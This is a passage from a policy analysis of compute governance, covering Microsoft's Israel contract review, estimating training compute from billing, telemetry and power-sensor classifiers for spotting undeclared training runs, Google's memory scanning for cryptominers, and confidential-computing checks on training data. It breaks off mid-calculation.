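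Campaigners welcomed the decision but wanted Microsoft to do more. Nasr credited a sit-in at Smith's office less than a month earlier, although Microsoft had opened the second review before the sit-in. In a Verge report reposted by techyes, he said the "vast majority" of the military's contract with Microsoft "remains intact". Amnesty International asked the company to turn its words into "meaningful measures". In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies. EFF called the decision a positive step and complained that Google and Amazon had not substantively answered its questions about their human rights promises.

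### Developments in 2026

According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, Microsoft continued its investigation in the spring of 2026 by sending a team to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the ministry. The team questioned Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, over a claim that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Haimovich's departure was announced in May. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office.

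Microsoft gave no such reason in public. It announced that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth, according to The National (2026). The National also reported No Azure for Apartheid's complaint that the company was trying to hide its own actions. If Globes is right, headquarters had trouble finding out what its own staff were doing, not only what was in the customer's files.

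Microsoft's final report, published in 2026, left Covington's findings unchanged and announced five follow-up steps. Microsoft is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts, and will periodically review how its policies apply as projects change. It is giving employees more guidance and has opened a channel for reporting misuse anonymously. It is also reviewing how staff in some countries handle security clearances, presumably because an employee with a clearance may be forbidden to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. The steps are mostly ways for Microsoft to learn about misuse from its own employees instead of from a newspaper, as it did in 2025, and they do not include reading customers' content.

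Microsoft lost business by enforcing its terms. Globes reported estimates that Israeli defense units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. Microsoft and the ministry reportedly wanted to renew their contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale. Amazon and Google are also believed to have accepted terms that make it harder for them to cancel agreements with the Israeli government. If so, they would find it harder than Microsoft did to enforce their own terms against the ministry.

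Another complaint that relied on an insider followed on December 7, when two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq. Palestinians must use this app to request Israeli permits for work, medical care and other purposes. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups' evidence includes technical logs from a Microsoft whistleblower, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed independently. According to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, a specialist at the lab said that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands consistently handled requests for functions ranging from surveillance to authentication. If that reading is correct, Microsoft could have checked its own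 logs to see what parts of the app did, without opening any user's files.

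## Experiments in telling what a GPU is doing without reading code or data

Microsoft could see from its records how much storage the Israeli military used, but it needed a tip from journalists to learn what the storage was for. A compute provider can learn more about an AI workload without opening any files. It can estimate the size of a training run from its usage records, and experiments suggest that it could tell training from other work, at least when nobody is disguising the workload.

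### Estimating the size of a run

A provider can apply the earlier formula to a customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization (the share of peak speed the chips achieve), the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The provider can work out everything it needs to estimate a training run's total computation from the bill, except utilization, the share of the chips' peak capacity that the run actually used. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50 percent, which would put the total between 2.3 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 operations. Detailed counters of the operations performed could narrow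 that range, but the ordinary "GPU utilization" reading could not, because it records only how much of the time a chip is busy, regardless of how much of its capacity it is using.

A provider that knows nothing about utilization can assume 100 percent, which gives 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Chips cannot exceed their peak speed, so this is an upper limit on the whole rental and on any single training run within it. However, an H100's peak speed is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and some developers now train partly in 8-bit. A cautious provider would therefore double the limit to 1.6 × 10^26, five times the original estimate. A reporting threshold of 10^26 would fall between the two limits, so the provider's choice of peak speed would determine whether it concluded that the customer might have crossed the threshold.

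Another method starts from the model itself. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens needs:

6 × 400 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are public, because it requires no guess about utilization. A compute provider normally lacks the details, but it can use the formula to check a customer's claims. If this customer claimed to have trained the same model on only 1.3 trillion tokens, that would account for a tenth of the estimated computing, and the provider could ask about the rest. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI include both a hardware-based approach and one based on the model's architecture.

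Electricity use is a poorer guide. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts, and a load of that size does not by itself identify a site as an AI data center. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power draw alone only weakly limits estimates of total computation.

### Telling training from other work

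The provider cannot tell from the total alone what the chips were doing. To find out, researchers train a classifier on telemetry, or measurements of the hardware's behavior. A classifier is software that learns from labeled examples to sort new cases into categories.

*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), an early source of examples, is a collection of monitoring logs from a university supercomputer. MIT and its partners hoped it would help operators schedule jobs, save energy, predict failures and identify policy violations. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), researchers ran ten common types of neural network and labeled the recordings, which included more than 17,000 series of GPU measurements. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data could distinguish the ten types with 95 percent accuracy.

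That result is now mainly of historical interest. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022) lists the GPU hardware as 224 servers, each with two V100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Heim and colleagues also doubted that the result would hold in commercial data centers, because the researchers who produced it had mostly run the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use.

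*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) reports a much broader test. The test used nine signals that Nvidia's standard monitoring software can read without slowing the chip down: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor cores and of the memory, and how much data flows in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari recorded the signals once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data center chip. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (using a finished model) and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

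Their software divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including average power, how fast memory filled up and whether power rose and fell at regular intervals. A random forest of 400 decision trees, which vote on the answer, then labeled each window as training or not. On runs it had not seen before, it was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly labeled 3.06 percent of the others as training (the false-positive rate).

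Training is recognizable because it involves more steps than inference. Both pass data forward through the model to get an output. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and updates the weights. Repeating these steps produces a regular pattern in the measurements.

A single snapshot would often mislead. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations that were not training, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore needs to follow a workload over time, although five-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones. Each time the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the remaining one, it was more than 99 percent accurate on undisguised work.

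Accuracy falls when someone disguises training as other work, to between 43 and 87 percent in the hardest cases.

The experiments were also small compared with the workloads that most concern governments. Each used at most eight GPUs in a single server, while a leading developer might use tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because the servers have to exchange so much data. This is plausible but untested. They also did not test inference for many users at once, a common commercial workload that a provider would especially need to avoid mistaking for training.

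Getting trustworthy readings is a more basic difficulty. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the operating system or hypervisor underneath. This assumption fails on bare-metal machines, where the provider would depend on readings from the customer's software. They consider tamper-resistant hardware necessary when the party being monitored controls the whole machine. The classifier would therefore be easiest to deploy on small shared machines, where governments need it least.

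### Sensors on the power cable

A provider can measure the electric current a GPU draws without relying on the customer's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply cable of one H200, a data center GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second, covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Weight updates were especially recognizable because memory speed limits that step and gives it a distinct pattern.

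In a study of GPU supply current dated November 24, Kimpson investigated whether a GPU was doing what its operator had declared. The idea goes back to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which proposed giving inspectors temporary access to the code so that they could confirm a chip was doing approved work while recording its power draw. Afterwards the inspectors would need only the power readings, which they would compare with the recorded "signature".

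In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 GPU. He trained a detector only on the work he treated as declared, which consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The detector flagged anything that differed from this work, so it needed no examples of training workloads. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training.

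Kimpson then ran the detector continuously on recordings from a separate day and had it raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm result is weak evidence because the GPU was busy for only about 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. The detector raised no alarm during those 28 minutes, but a test that short can't statistically rule out a true rate of as many as six false alarms an hour. The AI model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

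The method also depends on complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the GPU was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. When he left idle time out of the examples but still used it to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so high that the detector missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of a fault. An inspector can guard against this by occasionally running some known training to check that the alarm goes off. The recordings also need to cover more than one day. In a rough check, a detector given recordings from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

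A compute provider is better placed than a foreign inspector to use such sensors, because it owns the building. But it would have to buy and install them, and Kimpson did not test whether one probe could cover several GPUs.

### Ten true alarms and 306 false ones

Even a false-positive rate of 3 percent causes trouble when hidden training is rare. Suppose that customers have declared 10,000 workloads to be something other than training, and that ten of these are in fact undeclared training runs. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, and one verdict for each workload, the classifier would produce:

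true alarms: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

false alarms: 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

Only about 3 percent of the alarms would be real. In the experiment, 97 percent of the windows that the same classifier labeled as training were training. The figures differ because training made up more than 60 percent of the runs in the experiment but makes up only 0.1 percent of the workloads in this example.

The calculation applies error rates for 30-second windows to whole workloads, which may last for weeks. The number of false alarms could be much higher or lower, depending on how the provider combines results from the windows and which workloads it checks.

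| How the provider uses the classifier | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict for each of the 10,000 workloads | 10 | 306 |
| An alarm if any window in an hour looks like training | 10 | About 9,750 |
| An alarm if three of five windows look like training | 10 | About 3 |
| One verdict for each of the 100 largest workloads, if they include all ten hidden runs | 10 | About 3 |

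The two middle rows assume that errors in different windows are independent. This is unlikely, because an innocent program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. Combining windows removes occasional errors but not repeated ones, so the three-of-five rule would probably leave more than three false alarms. The exact number depends on the error rate for whole workloads, which Rahman and Tajdari do not report.

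Checking only the largest workloads is a safer improvement, because the provider can identify them from its billing records. Heim and colleagues recommend such a filter, which would exempt the great majority of customers from classification. It works for runs near 10^26 operations but misses the much smaller biological runs discussed earlier.

A provider can also make the classifier stricter, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to prefer a strict setting, to avoid bothering legitimate customers, and regulators to prefer a sensitive one. A law that makes providers run the classifier will therefore probably have to specify the setting too.

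### What declarations and questions add

Most training is legal, so recognizing it is useful only if the provider knows what the customer is supposed to be doing. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers with large clusters to declare their intended use. Automatic classification would then check the declarations, and staff would follow up on uncertain results. A developer that declared a large training run would raise no alarm, because the measurements would match.

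The provider could begin the follow-up with records it already has. A company that claims to be running a chatbot should be exchanging data with users over the internet all day, whereas a large training run has little outside traffic. If the traffic is inconclusive, the provider can ask the customer what it was running, for how long and on how many chips, and compare the answers with the bill. If these steps cleared 95 percent of the innocent customers and wrongly cleared one of the ten hidden runs, the 316 alarms would shrink to nine real ones and 15 false ones, few enough for a provider to reasonably investigate in depth.

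An inquiry is also much less harmful than a report to the government. If each of the 316 inquiries took two hours, one employee could finish them in about four months. Reporting every case to a regulator would mean reporting 306 innocent customers, and Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for that reason. Kimpson compares an alarm from his detector to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but is not itself evidence of a violation. The alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and it was on 99.8 percent of the time when the GPU ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI.

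Questioning customers works best when they are honest and have made a mistake or changed their plans. A customer that is hiding a training run can prepare plausible answers, and the provider may be unable to disprove them without seeing some of the code.

### How private the measurements are

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it observes the physical effects of computing without access to the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters. The classifier uses none of these, but someone with the same kind of measurements may be able to infer some of them.

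In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a GPU's power cable. Each kind of calculation in a neural network produced a recognizable signal, which dropped sharply between calculations. They could reconstruct the type, order and size of the network's layers from one recording, even when the network was about a hundred layers deep. They needed to know the size of the input, and got the best results if they had first practiced on the same kind of GPU.

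Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used no special sensor in *Energon*, so their evidence bears more directly on telemetry. They read power and temperature, two of the nine signals in Rahman and Tajdari's study, from Nvidia's standard monitoring tool about seven times a second. From two-minute recordings of transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, they identified the model family with more than 89 percent accuracy on average. They also classified hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, with 100 percent accuracy.

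That perfect score came from choosing among a limited set of known designs, which is easier than working out an unfamiliar one. The models were also small enough to run on a single GPU, and the researchers recorded inference, not training. A frontier model runs on many chips, and nobody in these studies tried to reconstruct one from readings taken once a second. Still, many developers keep the number of layers secret, and it is a hyperparameter, so the claim that telemetry reveals no hyperparameters is too strong. Customers have most reason to worry when their provider builds competing models or protects its records poorly, as did the company where SemiAnalysis's testers could retrieve every customer's measurements.

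Telemetry is less likely to reveal the customer's data. Maia and colleagues found that the size of the input affected their signal but its values did not. Finer measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from how some models route each token to different specialized parts. A model can process thousands of tokens in a second, so telemetry read once a second is very unlikely to reveal this routing. Heim and colleagues also warned of such leaks, and want providers to state clearly in their terms how they collect, store and use these measurements.

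To protect customers, a provider could run the classifier on each window, save only the label and delete the readings. With ordinary telemetry, deletion would save little money. Nine signals read once a second from each of 10,000 chips, at four bytes per reading, come to 2.8 terabytes over 90 days, which would cost about 59 dollars a month to store at the price used earlier. Recordings of electrical current at Kimpson's sampling rate would fill 31 petabytes and cost about 650,000 dollars a month, so deleting them would save money as well as protect customers. However, after deletion, a customer accused of hidden training could no longer ask an independent expert to check the readings.

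Customers can also turn telemetry off. Nvidia recommended this for sensitive purposes such as confidential computing when Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to the company. Doing so would also disable the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs. A government that wanted to keep customers' work confidential and still identify what their GPUs were doing would have to decide which measurements a protected chip may release, and to whom.

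### What the training data was

None of these experiments identified what a model's training data was about. A GPU multiplies matrices of numbers, and the same numbers could stand for English words, computer code or DNA. For models of the same design and size, the chips go through the same cycle of forward passes, backward passes and updates whatever the data. The numbers do have some effect on power draw, but no classifier in these studies used that effect to determine the subject of the data.

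Scher and Thiergart consider measurements of this kind unlikely to help verify a model's data or architecture. Their doubt about architecture is compatible with the work of Maia and Chaudhuri, because a competitor can profit from a good guess about the number of layers, but a regulator would need a result that holds up when the developer disputes it.

The measurements are equally unhelpful on safety testing. A classifier might detect that a developer was running a finished model, but not whether the prompts came from a test of dangerous biological knowledge or from ordinary users, or how the model answered. A person or a program inside protected hardware would have to examine the code, data or results, or someone would have to check them later against stored fingerprints of the run.

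## Google's memory scanning for cryptocurrency mining

Google already examines the memory of some customers' running machines, in addition to taking measurements from outside them. Its Virtual Machine Threat Detection service began as a way to detect cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing huge numbers of calculations.

Mining cryptocurrency on rented machines is rarely profitable unless someone else pays the bill, so attackers use stolen accounts. When Google previewed its memory-scanning service in 2022, Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cited a company report that attackers had used 86 percent of compromised cloud machines for mining. Customers have good reason to want the scan because they are usually the victims.

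### How Google reads a running machine

The scanner is built into the hypervisor, which gives each virtual machine its share of the server's memory and can therefore read that memory from outside. The customer installs nothing, and the virtual machine keeps running during the scan. Malware in the virtual machine has trouble disabling the scanner because the scanner runs outside it.

According to Google Cloud, the service scans each machine as soon as the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that. It gathers the names of running programs, how much processor time each uses, and information about the instructions they execute. It then compares this data with signatures of known mining software.

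Some signatures are hashes, short codes that change if the underlying data changes. The scanner hashes pages, the small blocks into which a computer divides its memory. A program's instructions are largely the same wherever the same version runs, so Google can hash a mining program in advance and look for the same hashes on customers' machines.

An attacker can defeat an exact hash match by modifying the program. Google therefore also searches for patterns that are hard to remove from a mining program, such as fixed numbers in a currency's mining algorithm. It writes these patterns as YARA rules, a format common in malware detection. Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* lists about 70 mining programs that the hashes cover, and ten pattern rules.

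When the scanner detects a match, it produces at most one finding a day for each suspicious program on each machine. The finding lists the machine, the time and the signature that matched. For a hash match, it also includes the miner's version and the share of pages that matched. If the scanner can identify the program responsible, it adds the program's location on the disk and the command that started it.

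Engineers often include hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, in the command that starts a training run. If the scanner wrongly flagged the training program as a miner, the finding might record those values, even though Google had no interest in them.

### Who turns it on and what Google keeps

The scan comes with the paid tiers of Security Command Center, Google's security product for cloud customers. It is on by default for customers who joined the Premium tier after July 15, 2022, and they can turn it off for one project or for their whole organization. Findings appear in the customer's security console, and the customer is responsible for stopping the miner.

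The service can keep much less than it reads, because the software can discard a page and its hash after comparing the page with the list. However, Google does not publish a retention period for all the data.

| Material | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| Memory contents | No published period |
| Temporary copies of disks, which the service searches for malware | Up to an hour after the scan |
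| Findings about threats | 90 days from the latest detection; 13 months if a Premium customer deletes the project |
| Diagnostic and statistical information | No published period |

Google uses memory contents as input to automated analysis and encrypts the data in transit, so some information evidently leaves the server. It is unclear whether this is raw memory or only hashes and other derived information. Google also uses reports from the scans to improve its services, though Google Cloud says customers can opt out by contacting support.

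Google says it scans the virtual machine's own memory and does not mention the separate memory on GPUs, which the scan probably doesn't cover. For most AI workloads, Google Cloud gives the customer's machine direct control over its GPUs and their memory, without the hypervisor managing each operation. The scanner can still catch miners that use GPUs, because they need a control program on the CPU. But during training, most of a model's weights are in GPU memory, along with the batch of data being processed.

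The scan also misses some of Google's largest AI machines. It does not support the Arm processors in the A4X and A4X Max, which Google Cloud offers for training large models. The A4X Max is also available only as bare metal, so it has no Google hypervisor from which to scan. Google's H100 machines use Intel processors, so the lack of Arm support does not affect them.

### Able to look, but not always allowed

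Google can inspect the software a customer runs on an ordinary virtual machine, but whether it does depends on the customer's settings and Google's own rules. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats*, reports that Google does not inspect processes inside customers' machines as part of its general efforts against abuse. Instead, Google infers mining from telemetry, such as unusual processor use or the rapid creation of many machines.

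This is compatible with the memory scan, which is part of a product the customer has bought. But it means that customers without the product are protected from inspection by Google's policy, not by a technical obstacle. Amazon, by contrast, removed its staff's means of reading memory on its Nitro servers. Google's service can search the disks of some Amazon machines for malware at the customer's request, but it cannot scan their memory because it has no access to Amazon's hypervisor.

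Google's customers can prevent memory scanning by renting confidential machines, which keep their memory encrypted so that the hypervisor cannot read it. On supported hardware, Google Cloud extends this protection to AI workloads on GPUs. The disk scan skips disks that customers encrypt with keys they manage.

Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* lets Premium customers who follow its security advice claim up to a million dollars in credits a year for mining that Google failed to detect. The program excludes confidential machines, so customers cannot claim credits if thieves mine cryptocurrency on those machines undetected.

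Because customers can turn the scan off, it is a poor model for catching dishonest ones. A bank that fears stolen passwords will leave it on, but a developer hiding a training run would disable it or rent a confidential machine. To use such a scanner for AI regulation, a government would have to make it compulsory and restrict the covered customers' use of confidential machines. Restricting those machines would remove a protection that honest developers have good reason to want, since it also makes their models harder to steal.

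### Why a new training run has no signature

Many online services look for images of child sexual abuse in a similar way. They compute a hash of each uploaded file and compare it with hashes of images that investigators have already identified. An ordinary hash changes if someone alters a single pixel, so services also use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses an image. A person has already judged what the original image shows, so the software only has to find matches.

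Mining software is also a known target, unlike a new training run, whose weights have never existed before and change at every step, and whose dataset may be unique. Some of the run's software is familiar, since most developers use the same few libraries, but a signature for PyTorch, the most popular library, would match both a student's homework and a frontier model.

A list of hashes could still help find a stolen model. The developer could give providers hashes of the weights without sharing the weights themselves, and few people would object to a search for stolen property. But it would only catch a careless thief, because converting the weights from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers changes the hashes, and further training changes many of the weights. A looser comparison, like those used to match images, might still work after such changes, but the scanner would need to find the weights in readable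 form.

The scan would also need to run at the right moment. If the weights spend five minutes in ordinary memory on their way to the GPUs, a scan every 30 minutes has a one-in-six chance of finding them. The chance is higher if the operating system keeps a copy of the file in memory, as it often does.

Signatures might also detect some biological data. A provider could hash public files of viral genomes, or write a pattern rule for long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, which represent DNA. But developers usually convert the data into numbers before training, and neither signature would match the result. The pattern rule would also flag hospitals and genetics laboratories that weren't training any model.

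### What a false match costs

A signature can identify a program correctly without showing how the customer is using it. Google's list of miners includes Geth, which people once used to mine the currency Ethereum. Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022, and Geth now mostly helps run its network, which Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ* allows without approval. Google may have avoided this problem by limiting the signature to old versions of Geth, but a signature for AI software would not show whether a customer is training a harmless model or a dangerous one, because the same code can train either.

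Longer lists also produce more mistakes. Suppose a provider scans a million innocent machines, and each signature has a one-in-100-million chance of wrongly matching any one of them. With 80 signatures, about as many as the programs and rules Google names, the expected number of false matches is:

1,000,000 × 80 × 0.00000001 = 0.8

With 8,000 signatures it would be 80. The real rate is unknown, because Google's documentation gives no error rate for the scan.

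The harm from a mistake depends on what the provider does next. A false finding from the memory scan wastes some of the customer's security team's time. Google separately enforces its terms, which prohibit mining without its written approval. It notifies customers of suspected mining whether or not they have bought the scan, and it can suspend their projects. A suspension shuts down the customer's workloads, and Google Cloud marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months.

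On May 19, 2026, Google wrongly suspended Railway, a company that hosts other businesses' software. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the suspension as part of an automated action against many accounts. Google restored Railway's access within about 20 minutes of the first failures, but Railway took roughly eight hours to recover. The outage spread to software that Railway hosted on Amazon's machines and on Railway's own, because the system that directed traffic to those machines ran on Google's cloud.

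TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) linked the action to a surge in abuse, particularly mining, and reported that Google had warned affected users. Railway said Google had not contacted it in advance. Neither account connects the suspension to the memory scan, so the suspension is evidence about the harm from automated enforcement, not about the accuracy of signatures.

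Google says wrongly flagged projects are extremely rare, and it answers most appeals within two business days. For a developer using 38,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, a two-day suspension would waste about $3.6 million of computing. In its advice on appeals, Google asks customers what they did to fix the problem, but adds that "we don't need to know the exact code you used."

### The objection that lists expand

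A provider that can search for one thing can usually search for another by adding to its list. Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Before each upload, the customer's iPhone would compare the photo's hash with a list of hashes from child-safety organizations. Apple could examine the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches, a threshold it chose to make false accusations extremely unlikely.

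Privacy groups and security researchers accepted that the first target was a terrible crime, but objected that a government could order Apple to search for political images or religious texts too, and that customers could not tell from a hash what Apple was looking for. Apple promised to refuse such orders and to use only hashes supplied by organizations in at least two countries. Critics doubted that it could keep the promise in a country where refusing was illegal. Within weeks, researchers had reconstructed Apple's hashing software and produced different, harmless images that had the same hash.

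Apple postponed the plan that September and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year it explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had argued. Because the system never launched, nobody knows whether its list would have grown. But in 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had already agreed to share hashes of terrorist images and videos, using a general method that online services had developed for images of child abuse.

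Google's memory scanner has expanded too. In the 2022 preview, customers had to opt in, and the service looked only for mining. It now also looks for rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence in the operating system, and for malware on disks, and it is on by default for newer Premium customers. These additions are good evidence that adding targets is easy. They are weak evidence that Google would add targets its customers opposed, because they all protect the customer and Peacock had announced that more detections would follow.

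If a government wanted Google to search for a particular AI model, Google might only need to add a new signature on the machines it already scans. Amazon would first have to build a way to read memory on its Nitro servers. A search compelled by the government would also be harder to defend in court than one Google chose to make.

Rules could limit the growth of the list of signatures. Google already publishes the names of the miners it looks for. A law could require the same for AI models and have an outside body approve additions and check that each signature matched its description. Apple's critics would probably reply that the next government could change the law. A customer with that worry can rent a confidential machine, which blocks the scan whatever is on the list.

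## Running an agreed check inside protected hardware

The confidential machines that block Google's memory scan can also run an inspection if the customer agrees. Confidential computing hides data from the provider and lets an outsider verify which software the hardware is running. A customer and a regulator can therefore agree on a checking program, run it on the customer's data and release only the result.

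### How a protected machine starts

Protecting an AI workload requires an Intel or AMD host processor that can isolate and encrypt a virtual machine's memory, and a GPU that supports confidential computing, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the two chips set up a protected connection.

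The host processor first creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a temporary key that never leaves the chip. The hypervisor can still start the machine and shut it down, but copying the memory would yield only encrypted data. This protection is stronger than that of the basic Nitro design, which Amazon could weaken with a software update.

The GPU then starts up and runs only firmware signed by Nvidia. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly, so its firmware and the driver (the software in the virtual machine that controls the GPU) agree on a secret key in a way that eavesdroppers cannot learn it. To send a batch of training data, the driver encrypts it and places it in an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the batch and decrypts it in its own protected memory. Each message carries a tag computed with the key, and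 the encryption changes with every message, so the GPU rejects any message an attacker has altered or resent. In servers with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs also encrypt the data they send each other, which Hopper GPUs do not.

Encryption does not protect the customer from bad software inside the machine. A dishonest provider could start a virtual machine whose operating system secretly copied everything, and the memory encryption would still work. The customer therefore asks for an attestation before sending any data. As the machine loads its software, each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing it control. The processor signs these hashes with a private key derived from secrets the manufacturer put in the chip, and the GPU produces a similar signed report on its own firmware and settings.

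The customer includes a random number in its request for an attestation, so that the provider cannot reuse an old one. It then checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If everything matches, the customer releases the keys that decrypt its data and model. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this process normally happens once, at startup, so it does not slow down later work.

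A matching hash is reassuring only if somebody knows what the software does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing source code that always compiles to an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare hashes, and a single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. However, Intel and AMD keep the lowest layers of their processors' software secret, so nobody outside those companies can rebuild those layers.

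The customer therefore still has to trust the chip makers. If a chip's secrets leaked, or a manufacturer misused the keys behind its certificates, someone could forge an attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the manufacturer to defeat the protection. That should reassure a customer worried about the provider's employees, or about a provider that builds competing models. It is less reassuring for a foreign customer worried about the US government, because Intel, AMD, Nvidia and the three largest cloud providers are all American companies.

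### One program, two parties

As described so far, the hardware protects a customer from its provider, but an inspection has to protect two parties from each other. Trask and colleagues explain how this can work with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. The millionaires write a short program that compares two numbers, reports who has the larger one, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts it on a protected machine. Both check the attestation to confirm that only this program is running, and then each sends an encrypted balance.

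For a regulator, one of the numbers describes the customer's training data and the other is a legal limit. Researchers were working on this problem before they had protected GPUs. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, a 2023 paper, explored ways to prove the makeup of a training set without revealing it, including a cryptographic method in which two servers each hold an unreadable share of the data.

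Cryptography of this kind requires less trust in chip makers, but it is slow. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to verify a single training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network from 2014. A large training run has many thousands of much bigger steps, so protected hardware is more practical for now.

### Checking for biological data

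Suppose that a law, like the 2023 executive order, sets a lower reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences, and that the regulator takes "primarily" to mean more than half of the training tokens. A developer rents machines to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^23 operations. Of those tokens, 800 billion are DNA and protein sequences and the rest are scientific text. The check could go as follows:

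1. The developer and the regulator agree on a program. It reads every record in the dataset, decides whether the record is a biological sequence and adds up the tokens. It may output only "more than half" or "half or less", together with a hash of the dataset.
2. The provider starts a confidential machine with this program on it.
3. The developer and the regulator each check the attestation.
4. The developer sends the machine the encrypted dataset and the key to it.
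5. The program calculates the share: 800 billion ÷ 2.4 trillion ≈ 33 percent. It outputs "half or less", and the hardware signs the answer and the hash.
6. The machine destroys its keys and shuts down.

The regulator now has good evidence for the answer but has not learned that the true share is 33 percent. The table shows what each party knows afterwards.

| | Provider | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
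| Who rented the machines, and for how long | Yes | Yes | If the provider reports it |
| Code, training data and hyperparameters | No | Yes | No |
| The checking program | If the others publish it | Yes | Yes |
| Exact share of biological data | No | Yes | No |
| Whether the share is above half | If the others share it | Yes | Yes |

The provider can still switch the machine off, so it can prevent an answer, but it cannot change one.

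The more times the regulator can run the check, the more it can learn about the exact share. If it could change the limit each time, seven yes-or-no answers would narrow the share to within one percentage point, because they can distinguish 128 possibilities. The agreement should therefore fix the limit and the number of runs. A yes-or-no answer also restricts how much a malicious program could leak, since each run releases only one bit besides the hash.

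Hardware guarantees that the agreed program ran, but not that the program is any good. Suppose it misses 5 percent of biological records and mistakes 2 percent of other records for biological ones, and that all records are equally long. It would then measure:

measured share = 0.95 × true share + 0.02 × (1 − true share)

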